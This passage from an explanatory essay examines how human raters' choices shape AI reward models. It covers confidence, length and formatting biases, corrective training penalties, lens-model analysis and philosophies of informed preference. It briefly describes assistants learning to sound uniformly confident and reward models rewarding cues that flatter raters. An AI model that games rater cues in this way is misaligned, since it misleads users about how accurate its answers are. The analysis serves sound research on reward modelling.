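It is reasonable to become somewhat more confident in a usually reliable source when a search turns up nothing against it. But someone who weighed the evidence correctly would, on average, become less confident in false answers. Participants' comments suggest that many counted the absence of a contradiction as confirmation, even when they hadn't understood the material well enough to recognise one. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Recchia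 and colleagues call this confirmation bias, although lack of expertise must also have played a part.

The AI-written list may have failed because much of it wasn't useful. For the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, compared with 55% of those it had marked as high priority. A current model might write a better list than GPT-4, but its wrong answers would probably also be harder to refute.

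Assistance worked better in the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, where it brought raters closer to the verified labels on objective questions. Those raters had examples with known answers to compare against, while Recchia and colleagues' participants had to find and interpret sources themselves in fields they didn't know.

Bowman and colleagues also reported in 2022 that people talking with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those conversations and suggest that, on the factual questions, people may have just answered when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't. Conversations that ended in a correct answer were shorter, with 4.5 messages from the person on average against 5.6, which fits this explanation. Another possible explanation is that people talked longer about harder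 questions. The study's other task, which asked about long stories, showed no such pattern.

A person who defers to the model whenever they are unsure can be more accurate than both the model and their own unaided judgement without noticing any model error they didn't already know about. Assisted raters may therefore agree more with the correct preference labels while relying on a new shortcut, deference to the model. To use assistance as a test of perception, a researcher has to check separately that it helps on the answers where the model is wrong. The cleanest test would show raters verified errors and ask them to choose again. Our first rater would then change many choices, while the second, who had already noticed the errors, would change none.

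### Penalising a reward model for using a cue

Developers may want a reward model to ignore a cue whatever the raters did. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, do this with a penalty based on *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another and is zero when the two are unrelated. Their training aims to maximise:

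I(predicted choice; prompt and answers) − λ × I(predicted choice; cue)

The first term rewards the model for using the answers to predict the raters' choices. The second penalises it for predictions that reveal which answer has more of the cue, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Neither term is practical to calculate exactly. The usual Bradley–Terry training handles the first. For the second, a small extra network uses the reward model's internal representation of a pair to predict, for example, which answer is longer. Training then alters the reward model so that these predictions become less informative. Earlier methods penalised the correlation between reward and cue, which can miss nonlinear relationships.

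The developer has to name the cue in advance and label every pair for it. Li and colleagues tested the method on formatting by repeating Zhang and colleagues' experiment, in which a few added pairs always favoured the formatted copy of an answer. These are the rates at which each reward model then preferred the formatted version, with 50% as the ideal:

| Training method | Bold | List |
|---|---|---|
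| Ordinary training | 89.0% | 92.5% |
| Ordinary training without the format-biased examples | 49.0% | 52.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues' correction | 50.5% | 53.0% |
| Mutual-information penalty | 51.2% | 52.0% |

All three corrections removed the injected bias, so comparing their other effects is more useful. Deleting the examples lowered accuracy in all four categories of a general benchmark for reward models. The mutual-information penalty lowered accuracy in one category, from 98.3% to 93.0%, and raised it in the other three, in one case from 71.4% to 80.1%.

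The penalty affected length less, which was already part of the data. The correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.533 to 0.468. We can't tell how much further it should have fallen, because some longer answers deserve higher scores. Li and colleagues also tested flattery by adding "Yes, you are right." to some answers, more often to the chosen ones. In the most heavily altered data, ordinary training reached 79.7% accuracy when the phrase appeared in the worse answers, and the penalty raised this to 86.2%. Penalising length as well gave 85.1%.

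These tests show that the method can remove a bias that researchers planted and therefore know is a bias. With real preference data, they don't start out knowing which preferences are biases. People in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* mostly preferred lists, so a reward model that gave lists no weight would leave out something readers seem to want.

Making a reward unrelated to a cue can also go further than ignoring the cue. Suppose again that factuality F and assertiveness A have a correlation of 0.3. A reward of 0.8F doesn't use tone at all, but it still tends to be higher for assertive answers, because they are slightly more factual on average. To remove that relationship, the reward has to become:

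0.8(F − 0.3A) = 0.8F − 0.24A

This reward gives an assertive answer a lower score than an equally factual but hesitant one. In practice the penalty is only partial, as the result for length shows, but applying it in full would replace a bias towards confidence with a bias against it.

### Letting people edit their weights

The methods so far leave it to researchers to decide which cues are shortcuts. Wojtowicz and colleagues put part of that decision to the people who made the choices. A language model lists reasons for choosing each option in a set of examples, then condenses them into a few named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films. After each choice, the person sees what the model infers from it, in words, and can correct it. The final weights θ minimise:

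prediction error + (λ/2) ‖θ‖² + (μ/2) ‖θ − θ̄‖²

The λ term keeps the weights small, as in ridge regression. The μ term pulls them towards θ̄, the weights implied by the person's corrections.

The researchers ran two preregistered experiments, with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Each person made 20 choices. One group saw no inferences, another could keep or remove each one, and a third could move it along a five-step scale from "skip" to "love". The table shows the change in how accurately the weights predicted choices left out of the fitting, in percentage points:

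| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions against random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding keep-or-remove feedback | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding feedback on the five-step scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The named dimensions produced the largest gain, even before people gave any feedback. Feedback added a smaller gain in three of the four cases and was most useful when the model had seen only a few choices. In the film experiment, keep-or-remove feedback didn't improve predictions, but people preferred the summaries based on it by 1.07 points on a six-point scale. People's approval of a description is therefore weak evidence that it predicts their choices.

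A description of a rater's values can be right even if it predicts their choices poorly. Suppose a rater sees the inference "you prefer confident answers" and deletes it, because confidence matters to them only as a sign of accuracy. If they keep choosing by tone, the edited weights will predict their choices less well but describe their values better, so prediction accuracy can't show whether the edit was right.

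A rater who believes that the confident answers were the accurate ones might also never make the edit, because "you prefer accurate answers" will look correct to them. The method assumes that people can recognise their own reasons, and it gives them no information about the errors they missed. The film and moral-dilemma tasks don't test this problem, because participants weren't checking facts.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also applied the named dimensions to AI answers, but did not test the feedback on people. The fifteen dimensions, which included clarity, structure and depth, captured only 6% of the variation between answers, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films, and they overlapped more. People correcting weights for AI answers would therefore have a less complete list to work with, and might find it harder to say whether they had valued an answer's clarity or its structure.

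### Which methods find a perception error

Style control and training penalties only remove a correlation between a cue and the choices or rewards. They give the same result for both of our raters, as do edited pairs when the researcher records only choices. Finding a perception error requires a measure of what raters believed about an answer, or a change in what they know about it:

| Method | Rater who takes confidence for accuracy | Rater who likes a confident tone |
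|---|---|---|
| Style control or training penalty | loses the weight on tone | loses the weight on tone |
| Edited pairs, choices only | prefers the confident version | prefers the confident version |
| Edited pairs, accuracy judgements | thinks the confident version is more accurate | sees no difference in accuracy |
| Expert fact-checking | misses errors, especially confident ones | misses none |
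| New choice after seeing verified errors | changes many choices | changes none |
| Editing the weights | may remove the weight on tone, or not recognise it | keeps the weight on tone |

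## What a weight can say about what people care about

Researchers can check whether attribute weights describe people's values by asking people what they value and comparing their answers with their ratings. Chen and colleagues did this with PRISM. Before the conversations, participants rated how important seven attributes were to them, including factuality, creativity and safety. They then scored up to four models' answers to each prompt from 1 to 100.

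Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, allowing for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen. Length had the strongest association with the scores, although the survey did not include a question about it. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher. Similarity in meaning to the prompt, a rough measure of relevance, was associated with scores 3.69 points higher, and lists and headings with scores 1.93 points higher. Refusals and disclaimers were associated with scores 2.14 points lower. Warnings and caveats, the text measure for safety, made almost no difference (0.05), even though participants had rated the importance of safety at 80.5 out of 100.

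These weights may not reflect what participants value. Length has the most weight and safety has very little, but the median answer was only 57 words long, so participants may have been rewarding complete answers over incomplete ones. Counting caveats is also a poor way to measure safety, since a bread recipe is safe without any.

People who call an attribute especially important should reward it more than other people do. To test this, Chen and colleagues let each attribute's weight vary with how important the person said it was, relative to their other priorities. With simple text measures of the attributes, the average effect was 0.09 points, which is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.30). When they instead used other participants' perceptions of the model that wrote the answer, such as how creative those participants had found it, the average effect rose to 0.93 points. People who cared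 about creativity tended to give higher scores to models that others found creative.

That effect is real but small. It adds less than one point when both the priority and the perceived attribute rise by one standard deviation, while a typical participant's scores for a single prompt spanned 52 points. It also isn't specific to single answers, because the perceptions describe models. Part of the effect comes from overall quality, since people usually found the models they considered creative to be factual and helpful too. After Chen and colleagues removed overall quality, the effect fell to 0.29, still clearly above zero. When they matched each priority with the wrong attribute, it disappeared (−0.06).

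Counting numbers and capitalised words seems to miss what people mean by "factual". A researcher who had only these text measures might have concluded instead that people don't act on their stated priorities.

### Judging quality through cues

Chen and colleagues interpret the gap with the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which people infer hidden qualities from visible cues. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, set out its usual mathematical form. It consists of two regressions on the same cues, X_j:

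truth = Σ e_j X_j + error

judgement = Σ s_j X_j + error

The weight e_j is how much cue j reveals about the truth, and s_j is how much the judge relies on it. If the two error terms are unrelated, the correlation between judgement and truth is:

r = G × R_e × R_s

R_e measures how well the cues predict the truth, and R_s measures how consistently the judge uses them. G is the correlation between the two regressions' predictions. It equals 1 when the judge weights the cues in the right proportions.

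Karelaia and Hogarth collected results from 259 judgement tasks. On average, G was 0.81, R_e was 0.79, R_s was 0.80, and judgements correlated 0.55 with the truth. G was lower for tasks with more than three cues (0.71) than for those with fewer (0.88). An AI answer has far more than three cues, so we might expect raters to weight those cues less accurately than people did in most of these tasks.

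A rater's weights can also become wrong without changing. Suppose that in human writing, a confident tone predicts accuracy with a weight of 0.6, specific references predict it with a weight of 0.3, and the two cues are uncorrelated. A rater who weights them in those proportions has a G of 1. If a language model sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong, the true weight on tone falls to zero. A rater who keeps using the old weights then has a G of only 0.45.

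Attribute weights resemble the judge's half of this model, with the rater's choice as the outcome. They show which cues correlate with that choice, but not whether the rater should trust those cues.

Karelaia and Hogarth found that replacing judges with regressions fitted to their own judgements would raise the average correlation with the truth from 0.55 to 0.64, because a regression applies a judge's weights consistently. A reward model could likewise be more accurate than the raters it imitates. But it would also apply their mistaken weights consistently, so it would routinely reward a confident tone even if raters trusted it only some of the time.

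### How well people know their own reasons

Relying on a cue doesn't require knowing about it. In a study described by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that position had mattered when the interviewer asked. (Arena has to correct for a similar effect, though its voters favoured the left.)

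Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices with general ideas about what causes what, rather than by observing their own thinking. These explanations are correct when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. Accuracy is a plausible reason to prefer an AI answer and bold text is not, so raters will tend to mention accuracy whichever of the two influenced them.

People can even reverse cause and effect. In another of the experiments, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw a version in which he was warm, and half saw one in which he was cold. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, and said these had made them like him less. In fact, his coldness had made the same accent seem irritating. Similarly, a rater who judged an answer accurate because they liked it may say they liked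 it because it was accurate. This would explain why Hosking and colleagues' raters found more factual errors in answers that were merely off-topic.

Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they acknowledge that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Later research has found more accurate self-reports. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes or films described by nine attributes and then report how much weight they had given each attribute. For homes, reported and fitted weights correlated at 0.80 on average in one study and 0.86 in another. For films, the average was 0.57. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages without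 them were still 0.75 and 0.82. People also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen every choice. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, gives 0.40 to 0.70 as the typical range for such correlations in earlier research.

These results are higher than Nisbett and Wilson's argument would suggest, but the participants had an easier task than raters do. They saw each attribute as a labelled value, so they could know that they had chosen a home for its size. AI answers don't come with a labelled score for factuality, so raters may know that they care about it without knowing which cues made an answer seem factual.

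People seem to know something about their taste for length, an attribute they can see directly. Chen and colleagues searched participants' written comments for requests such as "make it shorter". Participants who asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. By extrapolation, someone who asked for shorter answers every time would have a length weight close to zero instead of 5.56. The pattern held when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations. Participants' relative priorities among the seven surveyed attributes didn't predict the length weight.

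The search caught only about a fifth of the requests. Comments on a conversation also didn't predict the length weight in that same conversation, which is hard to explain. Still, asking about length looks more promising than asking about helpfulness if developers want to know how long people like answers to be.

### Weights as a record of what people want

The simplest interpretation of attribute weights is that people reward what they want, whether or not they would mention it in a survey. There are good reasons to believe it. A survey lets people call everything important, and PRISM's participants nearly did, rating fluency, factuality and helpfulness above 85 out of 100 on average. Choosing between two answers makes people give something up. People may also discover what they like only when they see it, especially with a technology they haven't used much.

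Some experimental evidence supports learning from choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared AI agents that received people's stated preferences about risk with agents that saw some of their choices. The agents that saw choices predicted people's decisions better on average, and as few as two well-chosen examples could be as useful as the stated preferences.

Preferences for some cues also seem to be lasting traits. Chen and colleagues found that people differed in how much weight they put on length, and that these differences persisted across conversations. The weights had a standard deviation of 0.17 around an average of 0.23 on a standardised scale. If these weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants prefer shorter answers. Fradkin and colleagues got the same figure for Arena, with different users and newer models. A passing whim or a quirk of one website would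 be unlikely to produce such close agreement, but a shortcut that most people share could.

However, the tests in which choices outperform statements usually measure how well each predicts further choices. If someone is always swayed by a confident tone, a model that predicts this will score well. The advantage of choices was also hard to find in PRISM, where learning a participant's own weights from their other conversations didn't improve predictions of which answers they would prefer. This is probably because most participants had only about six conversations.

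Some economists avoid the question of mistakes by defining preferences in terms of choices. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* contrasts this approach, known as revealed preference theory, with the classical view that people choose according to preferences they already have. In revealed preference theory, a preference is just a formal summary of choices. By this definition, accurately estimated weights are the raters' preferences. But then the weights give a developer no reason to act on them, because a developer who wants to build something good for users needs to know more than what those users clicked.

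The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside those choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Suppose a rater picks the confident answer about pruning roses and the cautious one about mixing medicines. In a regression with a single weight on assertiveness, this difference appears as noise. Both choices make sense if the rater wants to avoid serious harm, but we can't see that without knowing the rater's aim. Sen's argument fits with Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone can't separate wants from mistakes.

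### Weights as a record of mistakes

A rater who chooses a false answer believing it is true has not shown that they want false answers. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, the economist Harsanyi calls the preferences we observe in someone's behaviour their *manifest preferences*, which may rest on factual errors, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Their *true preferences* are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi thought ethics should be concerned with true preferences.

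Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* gives an example close to our raters' situation. Ron has pneumonia, and medication A is the best treatment, but he wrongly believes that B is the best and asks for B. His actual preference is for B, but his informed preference is for A, because he would choose A if he knew the medical facts. Nobody who wanted to help Ron would treat his request as evidence that he values ineffective drugs.

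A rater's *considered value* is what they would still endorse given time to reflect and the relevant facts, including the errors they missed. Hosking and colleagues' raters and Wen and colleagues' evaluators missed many errors. If these people care about truth as much as they say, the factuality weights fitted to their choices are too low.

Harsanyi also explains why a pleasant false answer isn't a fair substitute for a true one. He argues that people want real success and real affection, and wouldn't settle for an illusion even if they couldn't tell the difference. Someone who asks whether a mole on their arm is dangerous wants to know about the mole, so a soothing but false answer doesn't give them what they asked for, even if it leaves them happy.

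Under this interpretation, a researcher could call any choice they dislike a mistake. Harsanyi guards against this with his principle of *preference autonomy*, which says that a person's own wants are the final standard of what is good for them. We can call Ron mistaken only because he himself wants to recover. Similarly, an error in an answer counts against a rater's choice only if the rater wanted a correct answer, and a rater who asked for a tall tale may not have wanted one.

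Harsanyi also excludes some preferences, such as sadism and envy, from those society should try to satisfy, even if they are well informed. That is a judgement about which preferences should count, and developers make similar ones. To make a model safer, Movva and colleagues reversed Arena votes that had gone against refusals. The reversals didn't correct factual errors by the voters, many of whom would have voted the same way with every fact in front of them. Overriding them may well be right, but it needs a different justification from the one that applies to Ron.

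Nobody can observe an informed preference, because no rater will ever have all the relevant facts. Harsanyi describes it as a theoretical construct, since it concerns what someone would prefer under conditions that don't exist. But a researcher can give raters one missing fact at a time, and one may be enough when a response contains a wrong drug dose or an invented date.

### Weights as a description of perception

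Raters may also value exactly what they say they value and apply those values to answers as they see them. On this view, the weights on length and lists reflect how these features make an answer look informative or helpful, not a desire for the features themselves or a mistake about what matters.

Chen and colleagues' results fit this well. Besides the link between length and perceived factuality, answers with lists and headings seemed more helpful to participants. How much participants said an attribute mattered to their choice was strongly associated with how well they thought the answer performed on it (0.55 on a standardised scale) and almost unrelated to the text measure of that attribute (0.01). Their reasons were also specific. For example, participants who said they chose an answer for its creativity had usually rated it as creative, not just as good at everything.

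If this interpretation is right, raters already want accurate answers but lack a way to recognise them, so a developer doesn't need to change anyone's priorities to get better labels.

The timing is a weakness, because participants rated the answer's performance and gave their reasons together at the end of the conversation, after they had already put that answer first. They may have chosen it for its length or friendly manner and then credited it with qualities that would justify the choice, much as Nisbett and Wilson's students blamed the teacher's accent. Asking about accuracy before people choose would help, although the question might make them pay more attention to accuracy.

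Misperception also can't explain every preference, since someone who knows that two answers contain the same facts may still enjoy one more. These tastes differ between people. Many Arena voters reward tables and emojis that many others dislike.

### When there is no settled preference

All of these interpretations assume that the rater had a preference before the question came up. In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic reviews decades of evidence that people often don't. He thinks people form many of their preferences while answering.

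His best-known evidence comes from a casino in Las Vegas, where he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered gamblers pairs of bets such as these:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 11 in 12 to win 12 chips | 1 in 12 to lose 24 chips | 9 chips |
| Riskier | 2 in 12 to win 79 chips | 10 in 12 to lose 5 chips | 9 chips |

Gamblers chose the safer and the riskier bet about equally often. But when they stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer one set a higher price on the riskier one. The main explanation is that people pay more attention to whatever matches the form of the answer. Winnings are in money, so they count for more when people set a price than when they choose. When the prizes were dinners and cinema passes instead of cash, such reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

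The weights on the odds and the winnings therefore depend on how the researcher asks. Preference data also take several forms, such as Arena's votes and PRISM's scores from 1 to 100. If the same effect occurs with AI answers, the same people reading the same answers would have different attribute weights under the two systems, and neither set would be the real one. Economists eliminated the reversals in some market experiments, where people repeated the task, got feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency, but raters rarely work under such conditions.

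Ghafouri and colleagues apply this research to preference data. They distinguish four kinds of response. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion but responds because the task demands it. A *constructed preference* is one a person forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant. The other two are genuine preferences and artifacts, such as answers from a rater who misunderstood the task.

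Ghafouri and colleagues describe a PRISM participant who typed "Hello" on three occasions, got the same friendly greeting from the same model, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. They found 44 cases in which someone had scored an identical answer at least 15 points apart, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In one of the constructed preferences, a person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what came to mind.

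These 44 cases show that the problem exists but not how common it is, because the researchers selected them for their inconsistency. In the larger group of near-identical pairs, about one in five (136 of 683) had scores at least 15 points apart. PRISM participants also scored each answer alongside those of up to three other models, so someone with steady tastes might reasonably give a plain greeting a lower score when it appeared next to a charming one.

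Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM participant gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar pairs they rated. This figure is probably misleading. In an appendix, they count about 44,000 such pairs, and comparing the different models' answers within each PRISM conversation would alone produce roughly 41,000. If most of the pairs are of this kind, the "conflicting" scores are largely participants preferring one answer to another, which they were asked to do.

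In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people scored how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. Leaving out the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, so the inconsistency didn't cancel out. In simulated panels of five raters, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half took part, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did.

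The result depends on what counts as inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much a person's scores varied across different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, compared with random sets of that person's scores. They had no repeat ratings of the same prompts here. By their measure, someone who gives every prompt about self-harm a high score will look more consistent than someone who distinguishes a worried parent's question from a request for methods, though the second person may have thought harder. The 18.6% therefore shows that the choice of raters can decide what a dataset labels as harmful, but it is weaker evidence that the excluded raters had no real views.

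A better test used pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. In 71% of cases, people's two scores were within 15 points of each other, but in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One person scored a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 in one wording and 0 in another. However, the test used only three pairs, and a single researcher judged them equivalent.

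Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons, particularly those between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer, probably reflect stable preferences. They also accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning from. Their concern is with value-laden or ambiguous questions, such as whether an answer is politically neutral.

Non-attitudes shrink every weight because raters who have no opinion choose at random. Suppose that an attribute has a weight of 1.0, so an answer that leads by one standard deviation wins 73% of the time. If raters choose at random in 30% of comparisons, it wins 66% of the time and the fitted weight falls to about 0.67. Random choices can't create a taste for length or confidence that nobody has, but constructed preferences can, because people with no settled view are likely to choose based on the most visible difference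 between two answers. The resulting weight may be large and easy to replicate, as long as the screen looks the same.

Consistent choices aren't proof of a considered value either. The shoppers who favoured the stockings on the right were quite predictable as a group. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) grouped people by how stable their responses were and compared how they ranked the importance of each feature with the ranking inferred from their choices. The gap between the two rankings didn't differ significantly between the groups, so people with steadier answers weren't clearly better at describing what drove their choices.

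### A list that makes an answer easier to use

The right interpretation can depend on the attribute, so it helps to ask whether a rater would keep a weight after learning what it is based on. Suppose someone asks how to reset a router. Two answers contain the same eight correct steps, one in a paragraph and the other in a numbered list, and the rater picks the list. We then tell the rater that they nearly always choose lists and that the steps in these two answers are identical.

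The rater would probably choose the list again. It lets them find their place after looking away to press a button, and this benefit doesn't depend on any false belief about the answer. Here the weight comes close to measuring something the rater wants. They may have formed the preference on the spot, but that hardly matters if they endorse it afterwards and feel the same about the next set of instructions.

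Raters might not keep all of this weight. In PRISM, participants also found answers with lists and headings slightly more creative. If a list made a dull answer look original, a rater who noticed would have reason to discard that part of the weight. Raters would also want to limit where the weight applies. Someone who likes numbered steps in router instructions may not want them in a letter of condolence, and an average weight of 1.93 points across all prompts doesn't distinguish between the two.

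### A confident tone that hides an error

Suppose someone asks whether they can take two medicines together. One answer says flatly that the combination is safe. The other correctly says that it is safe for most people but not for those with kidney disease. The rater picks the flat answer because it seems clearer and more accurate. When we show them the missing exception, they switch. They were in the same position as Ron, and their original choice was a poor guide to what they wanted.

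They could switch on this question and still put some trust in confident answers, since confident answers were right more often than hedged ones in Zhou and colleagues' exam test. They would stop giving weight to tone only when someone has checked the facts. For the rater in our worked example who cares only about truth, the weight on assertiveness would then fall to zero.

The other rater in that example, who simply likes a confident tone, would still give weight to assertiveness even then. A published assertiveness weight averages over both kinds of rater, so its size doesn't show how many there are of each.

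Asking raters whether they would keep the weight won't establish whether it reflects what they care about. Almost everyone will say that accuracy matters more to them than tone, since that is the respectable answer and may be all they know about their own reasons. Having raters choose again after they see an error is better evidence, but pointing out the error draws their attention to accuracy, so they may overreact. A fair experiment would also give some raters a fact-check that found no errors and measure how much their choices changed.

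The two weights also differ in what happens when a developer acts on them. Numbered steps remain easy to follow even if an assistant uses them every time it gives instructions, but if it learns to sound confident in every answer, its tone no longer helps anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Raters who rewarded confidence only as a sign of accuracy would then have no reason to reward it, but many would keep doing so without noticing.
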